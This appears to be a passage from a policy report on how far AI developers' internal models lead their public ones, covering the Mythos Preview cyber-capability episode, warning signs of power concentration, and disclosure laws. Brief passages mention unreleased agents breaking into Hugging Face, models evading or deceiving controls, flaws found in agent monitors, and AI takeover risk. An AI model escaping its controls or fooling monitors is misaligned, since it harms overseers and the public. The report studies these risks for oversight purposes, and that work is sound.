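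After GPT-4o, every figure in the table is under a month. Companies may be calling in testers later rather than releasing models sooner. Anthropic described the testing arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Its staff used snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, so that model was probably useful inside the company well before Apollo received it. The sample is also selective, as miclchen points out, because it covers only models with published dates.

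The lower bound on the time lag may be too high, because testers often get an early snapshot and the model may improve before release. OpenAI's First Proof model solved two problems when the company first tried it and at least three more as training went on, two of them within two days of each other. If a snapshot from 10 July was weaker than the GPT-5 that went on sale on 7 August, OpenAI did not yet have a model as capable as the public one on that date, and the bound would be shorter than 28 days. The bound holds for companies that settle on a final version before they call in testers.

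Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days are appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks. Testers had only two of the eight models in the table, GPT-4o and GPT-5, for that long before release, and METR's actual work on GPT-5 took three weeks. If every developer gave testers the full 20 business days with a finished model, the lag would be at least four weeks, so better testing would somewhat widen the measured gap.

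### Models that governments hold

The best-documented periods in which governments had access to a model before the public were short and for testing. The UK institute tested Opus 4.5 for eight days before its release. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week with that model and another with Opus 4.6. Officials with such access learn what is coming but have little time to use the model for anything else.

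Governments also buy versions of AI models that the public can't use. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models available only to people working in classified environments. US national security agencies were already using them. Anthropic said these models refused less often when given classified material, but nothing suggests that they were a generation ahead of the public ones. In other cases governments got access later than the public. Microsoft did not have a version of GPT-4 running for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet until May 2024, more than a year after the public could use GPT-4.

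No government is publicly known to have trained a general-purpose model better than the companies' best. This is only weakly reassuring, because a government can classify such a project and punish anyone who talks about it. A government has held a lead of this kind in cryptography, and outsiders could work out its dates only after it had ended.

In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). The cipher uses small tables that replace one group of bits with another. Neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how they had chosen the values in these tables, and critics suspected a hidden weakness.

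The real secret was an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences turn up much more often than others, the attacker can use the pattern to work out parts of the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published this method around 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, while versions with slightly different tables were much weaker.

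Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained why in 1994. His team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA they kept quiet, because explaining the design would have revealed the method and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries. The public took about 16 years to catch up, and learned that there had been a lead only four years after that. In the 1980s, comparing published research would not have revealed the gap.

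A mathematical secret like IBM's is easier to keep than a large AI model, because it can stay in a few people's heads. A leading model needs data centres and a large staff, and its owner usually wants to sell something. But a new training method is more like IBM's secret, and it could give a company or a state a long lead without any visible sign. A secret lead can also protect the public, as in the DES case, where the tables made the cipher safer for everyone who used it.

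### Whether the gap has grown

GPT-4 spent about seven months inside OpenAI. Three years later, Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public for three to four months. Two completed delays at different companies are too few to show that delays are getting shorter. If OpenAI keeps the model behind the manuscripts internal until April 2027, its delay will match GPT-4's.

Informal estimates are no more precise. A participant in an online discussion assumed that internal models were usually about six months ahead of public ones. Another replied that this was not true in general, and that internal models led by several months only in particular abilities, such as olympiad mathematics. The second view fits the known cases better. Most of those cases involve mathematics or cybersecurity, and almost nothing is known about the gap in persuasion or political strategy.

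There is stronger evidence that a month of delay has come to matter more. OpenAI's perplexity chart shows rapid progress in pretraining during 2026, with what Mowshowitz calls "a further gap" to the next internal model. Internal models also advanced rapidly in what they achieved, from an olympiad medal in July 2025 to the Riemann hypothesis 16 months later. But public models were improving as well. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The internal successes show how fast the best models improved, but they don't by themselves show that the public fell further behind.

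Companies also disclosed far more in 2026 than before. If OpenAI had a similar gap in 2024 but did not disclose it, the record would show the gap widening when only disclosure had changed.

The most dramatic claims come from Mills's unnamed sources, who called the internal models at both companies "far more powerful" than the public ones and hard to control. The first claim has public support in the case of OpenAI, which said its Navier–Stokes model was stronger than Astra and has published internal perplexity figures. The support is thinner for Anthropic, which has described an unreleased version of Claude doing remarkable mathematics but has not said how it compares with the Claude models on sale. Neither company has published a score that would show whether "far more powerful" is a fair description.

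## Whether a wide gap shows power concentrating

Even if every developer published comparable scores for its internal models, the scores would not settle whether a small group was gaining control over others. People can test the capability gap as a warning sign by asking how often it is wide when power is not concentrating (a false alarm) and how often power concentrates without a wide gap (a miss).

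How reliable a wide gap is as a warning also depends on how common concentration of power is. Suppose that 5 companies out of 100 are concentrating power, and that the gap is wide at 80% of those companies and at 30% of the harmless ones. Wide gaps would then appear at 4 dangerous companies and about 28 harmless ones, so only about one warning in eight would be real. These numbers are invented, but false warnings will outnumber real ones whenever the danger is rare and a wide gap often has an innocent cause. In this example, a wide gap still raises the chance that a company is concentrating power from 5% to about 12%, which is a good reason to look more closely but hardly a reason to intervene.

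### False alarms

A shelved model can widen the gap even though it gives nobody power while it is unused. GPT-6.1 Astra would have counted towards the gap after OpenAI cancelled its release, provided that it scored higher than the public models. But OpenAI had by then paused tool use for its most capable models, so its staff could have done little with it. A company can quickly start using a shelved model again, however, so outsiders can dismiss the gap as a warning sign only if they know who could reverse the decision to shelve the model and who would notice.

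A lead in mathematics alone would also be a false alarm. The unreleased OpenAI model that produced hundreds of proofs brought the company prestige, but a proof doesn't let its owner spy on people or give them orders. However, proofs are the easiest results for outsiders to check, so a lead that appears confined to mathematics may be much broader. Some mathematics is also dangerous in itself, like IBM's secret method of attacking ciphers. We can call the alarm false only if someone has tested the model's other abilities and found them ordinary.

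### Misses

The measured gap can be close to zero even when insiders have abilities that customers lack. Anthropic reported the cybersecurity results of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together, as the strongest of any models it had released. Fable 5.1 is the public version, and its safeguards block many requests that could help an attacker. Mythos 5.1 is for users Anthropic has approved. An index that scored both models at full ability would show no gap between them. Scoring Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on would reveal the difference, but only in the abilities tested.

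The gap does not easily capture differences in how much people can use a model. When Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations, it set aside up to $100 million in credits for them and said it would later charge $125 per million output tokens. Ignoring the cost of input, the credits would buy up to 800 billion tokens at that price, and a volunteer programmer with $1,000 could buy 8 million. If Anthropic had opened the model to everyone that day, the gap would have been zero, but the organisations together could still have generated up to 100,000 times as much output as the volunteer.

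Governments can have privileged use of a model that anyone can buy. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) to guide its use of Mythos and adapt the model to particular tasks. Mythos was not public at the time, so the gap was wide anyway. But the same help with a public model would also give the agency an advantage, which benchmark scores would not reflect.

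### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is the best test so far of what a wide gap means, because its lead was in an ability that could help someone take power. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

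These are a developer's claims about its own product, though the maintainers of the software had fixed all three examples. Some sceptics argued that cheaper public models could find many such flaws if run over enough code, and that the real advance was in turning flaws into working attacks. If they were right, part of Anthropic's lead came from how much computing it was willing to use.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted model release for defensive work. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026), a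 small group from a private online forum, who were not on the list, also got access to the model on the day of the announcement.

The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* cites an Axios report that the NSA was also using the model and that Britain's intelligence services had access through the country's AI Security Institute. The NSA belongs to the US Defense Department, which was trying to stop buying from Anthropic because the company would not let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Financial Times reported that the NSA used Mythos for offensive operations. TechSpot notes that it was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers took part in live hacking, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

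Anthropic soon lost some of its control over the list. In late April it proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, but White House officials objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials were concerned about security, and that some worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. By 2 June, after talks with the government, the company was able to add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

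A week or so later, Anthropic launched two new models. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available to all users, but Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company by letter to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

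If Fable 5 was the best public model that week, the capability gap widened overnight. Anthropic had not improved its internal models, and it could no longer earn income from its best products. An observer who watched only the gap might have suspected the company of hoarding power, even though the government was the one exercising power.

*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late June that even some NSA staff could no longer use the model. By early July, the administration had cleared more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use it, according to *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026). In October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing list with a programme of three access levels, for which security professionals could apply.

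How long the public had to wait depends on what counts as a comparable model. Fable 5 went on sale about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, but it was available for only a few days before the government's order. Mythos Preview had stood out for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Fable 5 had filters against them. By October, more than seven months after staff first used Mythos Preview, people still needed Anthropic's approval to use that ability in full.

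It is harder to say when a rival caught up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* put the best open-source models less than a year behind the leaders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the demonstration that apparently worried the government. Those flaws were minor, so finding them does not show that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI restricted the advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September, so it probably had something comparable by then, about six months after Anthropic.

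### How commentators read the episode

Commentators who knew Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups drew opposite conclusions from Glasswing. Some thought it protected against coups, since plotters would find it harder to hack military or other critical systems if defenders had fixed the flaws in them. The project also brought AI developers into regular contact with the organisations that run important infrastructure, which could help in an emergency.

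The results partly support this reading. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said the work was now held up by checking, reporting and repairing them. Until the flaws are repaired, each one added to the list is another target for anyone who gets hold of it.

Others saw Glasswing as an example of the danger. A private company was deciding, without agreed rules, who could defend themselves against a new kind of attack. A country that needed an American company's permission to protect its networks would be less independent, and people plotting a coup would have a good reason to infiltrate or pressure that company. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself, though there is no sign that it did.

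Some went further and exaggerated the change by predicting that the public would never again have the best model of its day. The public did not have the best model even when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, because OpenAI already had GPT-4. OpenAI had also withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 before releasing it later that year.

Both sides accept that a few organisations had a dangerous ability before everyone else. They disagree about whether the power to attack matters more than the power to decide who gets the tools to attack and defend. Events since April give the critics a strong point, because the White House fought over the list of users within weeks and took control of it within three months. But nobody is known to have used the lead to seize power, and the number of organisations with access grew from about 50 to about 200 before the government stepped in. The size of the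 capability gap is consistent with both accounts.

### Companion measures

Other information, most obviously the number of people with access, could make a wide gap easier to interpret. Anthropic's terms limit most of the two hundred organisations with access to defensive work. Someone worried about a takeover would therefore want to know how many people can give the model any instruction they like, and how many others can see what those people do with it. Abuse is easier to hide when there are very few users, but theft is more likely when there are many, as the forum group's success suggests.

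How much computing power a company gives to internal use would show whether it is exploiting its lead or only has one. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks, but that description gives no amount. OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays is more useful because people can follow it over time. Neither computing power nor this ratio would show what the work was for. A company might devote most of its chips to an internal model because it was training a harmless successor.

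A developer's lead over its nearest rival matters because competitors with similar abilities can check each other. If two developers' internal models are both 10 points ahead of public models but only 1 point apart, neither developer has an overwhelming advantage over the other. Measuring this lead would require comparing both developers' internal models. A small lead would be less reassuring if both developers worked for the same government or had agreed to cooperate.

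What someone could do with a lead depends on its domain. A lead in hacking, weapons design or political persuasion is more worrying than one in making spreadsheets. A lead in AI research is a special case, because a company could use it to gain a lead in everything else. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not sped up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

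Finally, the length of a head start matters relative to the time it takes to do harm or prevent it. Anthropic thought that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years. A head start of three and a half months is therefore short for defenders, but an attacker might need only a few days.

The table applies these measures to three models. Only a few cells contain numbers, and the row on computing power is nearly empty.

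| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra, after OpenAI shelved it | OpenAI's model behind the manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | Anthropic staff; about 50 organisations in April, about 200 by June | OpenAI staff, number unknown | OpenAI staff, number unknown |
| Computing power for internal use | "Heavily" used; amount unknown | Unknown | About 4,000 mathematics problems; total unknown |
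| Nearest rival | Probably about six months behind | Unknown | Anthropic, which had similar successes in mathematics |
| Domain of the lead | Finding and exploiting software flaws | General | Mathematics; other abilities mostly unknown |
| Duration | 3½ months until a filtered public version; over 7 months for full access | About 7 weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra | At least 12 weeks by 24 November 2026 |

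Combining measures would reduce the number of false alarms. In the invented example, an alarm that goes off only when the gap is wide, few people have access and the lead is in a dangerous domain might go off at 5% of the harmless companies instead of 30%, and at 60% of the dangerous ones instead of 80%. It would then go off for 3 dangerous companies and about 5 harmless ones, so nearly four alarms in ten would be real. But it would miss two dangerous companies out of five. It would also never go off for a company that sold its best model and quietly ran an unfiltered copy on a huge number of chips. Catching that company would require treating heavy internal use by a few people as a warning sign even when the gap was zero.

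### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index, which a group of academics proposed in 2025, would measure power instead of capability. Its designers define power as a relation in which one party gets another to act in line with its wishes, so they would assess each pair of parties separately. They would begin with four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society (the general public and the organisations that represent it).

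For each pair, A and B, the index would record several things:

- A's bases, which are resources such as data, money or a capable model.
- A's means, the ways in which A can use those resources to influence B.
- The scope, or the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect.
- The degree, or how much A can change the likelihood that B will act in a certain way.
- What it costs A to exert influence, and what it costs B to comply.

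The dispute over Mythos 5 shows how this would work. Anthropic's base was the model, and its means was granting or refusing access, which let it influence how hundreds of organisations protected their software. The government's base was its legal authority, and its means was a letter. The letter probably cost the government little to send, and refusing to comply could have been very expensive for Anthropic. Measuring the capability gap would account for the model but not for anything that let the government switch it off.

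The index has limits too. Its designers focus on power that someone exercises. If a company keeps a dangerous model in reserve, the index would count the model as a base, but there would be little else to record until the company used it. The gap might reveal the danger earlier. A single score for technology companies would also not show a contest between two of them, or between a chief executive and the staff, although the designers say the final version could divide the groups more finely.

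The index is still only a plan. Its designers have worked out the theory, which is the first of ten steps that an international handbook recommends for such measures. They suggest choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own until the results settle. This would take time and would have to be repeated as AI changed. They also warn against adding unlike kinds of power into one number, and the same caution applies to combining the gap and its companion measures into a single score.

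### Why nobody can validate a threshold

A warning sign needs a threshold, such as a gap of 10 points or a lag of six months. Testing a threshold would mean comparing past cases in which a small group used AI to seize power with cases in which nobody did. There are no known cases of the first kind, so nobody can say what share of AI-enabled takeovers a 10-point threshold would catch.

The cases without a takeover are not much help either. Eight internal models have at least roughly known dates, from GPT-4 to the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof, and no takeover followed any of them. If every such gap carried the same chance x of a takeover, the chance of seeing none in eight would be (1 − x)⁸. This is still about 5% when x is 31%, so eight cases without a takeover cannot confidently rule out a risk of nearly one in three per gap. Most people would put the risk from those models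 far lower, but because of what they know about the models, not because of the count. For the same reason, the record so far is weak evidence about future models that could do much more.

Even with long experience, deciding where to draw the line would take judgement. Competition authorities have studied mergers for decades with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares of all firms in a market. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. US authorities used 2,500 as the line for a highly concentrated market from 2010 and lowered it to 1,800 in 2023. Where they set it depends partly on how many harmful mergers they will tolerate to avoid blocking harmless ones.

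### What a graded response could rest on

People can respond sensibly to a rising gap without a validated threshold if they match the cost of each step to the strength of the warning. Let p be the chance that power is concentrating, L the harm if it is, r the share of that harm a step would prevent, and C the cost of the step. The step is worth taking when p × r × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C ÷ (r × L). The table uses made-up values, with L set to 1,000,000.

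| Response | Cost (C) | Share of harm prevented (r) | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the company | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Inspection by outside experts | 200 | 2% | 1% |
| Compulsory halt to using the model | 100,000 | 50% | 20% |

In the earlier example, a wide gap alone raised p to about 12%, which would justify questions and an inspection but not a halt. Adding the companion measures raised p to nearly 40%, which would also justify a halt. Nobody knows the real values, but asking questions is so much less disruptive than stopping a company's work that the steps would stay in the same order even if these numbers were far off. The answers would also improve the estimate of p before anyone had to consider a halt.

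Observers could also compare a company with its own past instead of with a fixed threshold. If a developer usually releases models after four months and has now kept one for nine, observers have a reason to ask why. They could also collect reports of near misses, as airlines do because crashes are too rare to learn from alone. The Mythos episode had at least two: strangers used the model on its first day, and an intelligence agency reportedly used it for attack while its developer promoted it for defence.

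The authority to halt a model also gives power to whoever holds it. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. The letter Anthropic received on 12 June gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

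## What developers disclose about internal models now

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires companies to report the capability gap between their internal and public models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do have rules that touch on internal models, and a regulator or a patient outsider might be able to work out the gap from the reports that developers must file under those rules. They would need either the date on which a developer first had the model it now sells, to calculate the time lag, or a comparable score for its best unreleased model, to calculate the capability gap.

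### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first of the American laws to take effect, in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

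A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and how the company reviews its safety measures before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Because a framework describes procedures, it may not reveal whether the company has an unreleased model.

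A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's release date, intended uses and general restrictions, and large developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments and the results. No developer has to disclose when its staff began using the model or how it scored on a standard test, so a developer can comply fully without revealing how long it used the model internally before release.

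SB 53 defines "deploy" as giving a model to any third party to use, copy, modify or combine with other software, unless the third party gets it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A restricted release therefore requires a transparency report. Anthropic probably had to publish one for Mythos Preview as soon as the first Glasswing partners got the model, although the public could not use it. A developer does not have to publish a report when it gives a model only to outside testers or to its entire staff.

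The provision most relevant to the capability gap requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not specify what a summary should contain. One company might name an unreleased model, date its first use and list its scores, and an official could easily work out the gap from that, while another might report only that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

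The public sees neither version. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027 the office will produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly report, but it will cover only safety incidents.

The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger problem for anyone worried about concentrated power. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a chief executive closely directed a model while it hacked a rival, the attack might not count, because the executive was arguably providing human oversight. A gradual takeover that injured nobody and destroyed nothing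 would not count either. A company could assess all these risks honestly and never consider whether its lead gives a few people too much power.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives them some reason to keep the summaries accurate, although the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A company that lied about how far ahead its internal model was would break this rule only if the lie also misled people about catastrophic risk.

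Officials might also learn of an internal model from an incident report or an employee. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and they note any connection with internal use in the report. But most incidents count as critical only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. No injuries have been reported from the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased agents, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

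SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. An engineer who noticed that two executives had a private version of the best model would probably have nothing to report under the law, because keeping one is legal.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the governor signed an amendment containing the final version. That text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's SB 53 almost word for word on catastrophic risk, transparency reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risk. The public will therefore learn no more about the gap from the RAISE Act than from SB 53.

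Officials in New York will have somewhat more power. A developer needs the agreement of the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services to depart from the three-month schedule. The office can also pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing mentions only incident and whistleblower reports. Most importantly, the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that it decides would help safety and transparency. It could presumably require dates or scores for unreleased models without new legislation.

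Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners, but not its models. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a listed company must name only owners of at least 50%, and will often have none. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that confined an internal model to its Californian offices might not have to tell New York about it.

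Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those of the other two states. Developers will have to submit the same confidential summaries every three months. SB 315 passed the state's House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

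The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises without taking notes.

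The audit covers the part of the law that requires summaries of internal-use risk, so an auditor should be able to see the assessments behind them. These could well include dates and scores for unreleased models. However, the auditor's report covers whether the company followed the rules and how good its internal controls are. The company publishes a redacted copy within 30 days, and state officials also get only a redacted copy. The auditor is therefore best placed to work out the gap between internal and public models but has no duty to do so, and confidentiality rules may prevent the auditor from telling anyone else.

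The law's wording suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of products. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", but a model that never leaves the company doesn't count as deployed under the law.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to its more detailed measures on risk assessment and reporting.

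It is debatable whether these rules cover a model that nobody outside the company can use, but Kwon and Casper think they usually do. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use, but for general-purpose models it refers to placing them on the market. Under a recital, an introductory passage that helps people interpret the Act, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use an internal model through such a system, with tools and access to the company's code, so on this reading the rules would cover most internal models in serious use.

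The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper, relying on Pistillo's analysis, think the second exemption protects, for example, models that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them, but should not protect a model that helps a company build its next product. They acknowledge that the boundaries are untested.

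The Code's Model Report, which contains detailed evaluation results, would be the most useful document for measuring the gap. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure that also requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper say a developer must provide this report only when it places a model on the market. For an internal model, they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, along with any reports of serious incidents.

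This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital. If an internal model counts as being on the market, its developer should have to provide a Model Report too. European regulators may therefore be entitled to the evidence they need to work out the gap, or may get almost none of it, depending on an unsettled legal question.

### A model kept internal for six months

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules. It is unclear which internal models the rules cover, assessments happen at fixed points while models keep changing, and regulators depend on companies for information. To see how much each gap matters, suppose a large Californian developer opens a new model to 40 researchers on 1 February 2027, to all its staff on 1 May, and to the public on 1 August.

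In February the researchers use the model to find bugs in the company's training code. This tests what the model can do, but the researchers also rely on it because they keep the corrections. California and New York expect a risk review before "extensive" internal use, but neither state defines the word. It could mean how long the model is used, how much it is used or how far the company depends on the results. A cautious company would do the review before 1 February, while another might argue that extensive use began on 1 May, halfway through the six months. In Europe the second company could say that the model was still in development until May and therefore exempt under Article 2(8).

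This ambiguity matters less for the three-monthly summaries, which cover any assessment of risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. The company would have to summarise whatever it had assessed since February, but it could postpone the assessment and have nothing to summarise.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would leave developers more room to avoid scrutiny. It would require them to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, arguably even for an internal model. But the bill would penalise developers for deploying a model in breach of the rules, and it defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody. The company in the example could therefore ignore a request until 1 August without breaking that prohibition.

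The model also changes during the six months. In March the company trains it further on its own code, and in April it connects the model to the computers that run its experiments. A summary from the end of March would describe a weaker system than the one the company's staff use a month later. Under the state laws, the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose, and it can treat each of a hundred small changes as minor. The EU Code is somewhat stricter because it mentions new tools and more computing power as reasons to update a Model Report, but the developer still judges whether the changes have materially undermined its earlier safety case.

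This seems the least serious of the three problems for measuring the capability gap. If the model improved by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would gain nearly 4 points between quarterly summaries. A score up to 4 points out of date would still be far better than no score, and a series of scores would show whether the company's lead was growing.

The most serious problem is the lack of independent information. The company does not have to tell the public anything about the model between February and July. Kwon and Casper worry that regulators cannot demand information until they know which companies the rules cover. New York's register of developers addresses this, but California has no equivalent. The worry seems exaggerated for the leading companies, because regulators don't need a register to know that OpenAI and Anthropic are large developers. But they don't know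 which internal models to ask about. They would receive one or two summaries without the underlying test results, and neither California nor New York gives them a way to check what the company wrote.

An accident or a boastful employee might reveal the model before August. Otherwise the public would first learn of it from the transparency report, which would give 1 August as the release date and could omit that staff had been using the model for six months. Regulators in some other industries get access earlier. Kwon and Casper mention that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. Their paper appeared before Illinois passed its audit requirement, which from 2028 will let at least one outsider check the company's account.

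### What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies have sometimes disclosed more than any of these laws require. The system card for Mythos Preview gave the date Anthropic opened the model for internal use, which SB 53 did not require, and the company published detailed benchmark results before the public could use the model. Outsiders could use the date and the results to estimate both the lag and the gap for that model.

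Other voluntary statements are harder to use. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average. Outsiders can infer from that figure how valuable the model was to the company, but not how it compares with the best model on sale. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models, which shows that the company uses its own tools for AI research but not how good an unreleased model is. Companies have no standard way to report such things, so outsiders can't compare their statements. OpenAI's perplexity figures come closest to a score for an unreleased model.

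Some outsiders see more than the public does. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises were about safety, but they show that a company can let critical outsiders examine internal material without publishing it.

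Nobody yet has both a right of access to AI developers and the job of measuring the gap between their internal and public models. The evaluators who signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 may be able to record when each important checkpoint appeared, but measuring the gap is not their main task, and OpenAI could presumably end the arrangement because it is voluntary. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see internal documents but no instruction to test models.

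### Models that governments hold

The state laws place almost no obligations on governments. New York and Illinois define the "person" who develops a frontier model as nongovernmental, so an agency that trained its own model would have no duties under either law. California's law has no such definition, but its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a test designed for businesses. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

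A developer that sells a substantially modified model to an intelligence agency may have to publish a transparency report, because the agency is a third party. But there are large exceptions. The developer can redact anything that would endanger national security, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

All three states also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer assessing the dangers of its internal model could therefore leave out what a federal agency might lawfully do with it. The exclusion does not cover unlawful use, such as a coup, but to report that risk, a company would have to tell a state agency in writing that officials it works with might break the law, which few companies seem likely to do.

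Outsiders are therefore left with the press. Journalists, not regulators, told the public that the NSA was using Mythos Preview.

### The disclosures compared

| Instrument | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Can the recipient infer the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (SB 53 now, RAISE Act from 2027, SB 315 from 2028) | Being a large developer | Procedures for managing risk, including from internal use | Public | No |
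| Transparency reports (all three states) | Giving the model to a third party other than a tester | Release date, intended uses, summary of risk assessments | Public | Only if the developer adds the date of first internal use or comparable scores |
| Internal-use summaries (all three states) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | State officials, in confidence | Only if the developer includes dates or scores |
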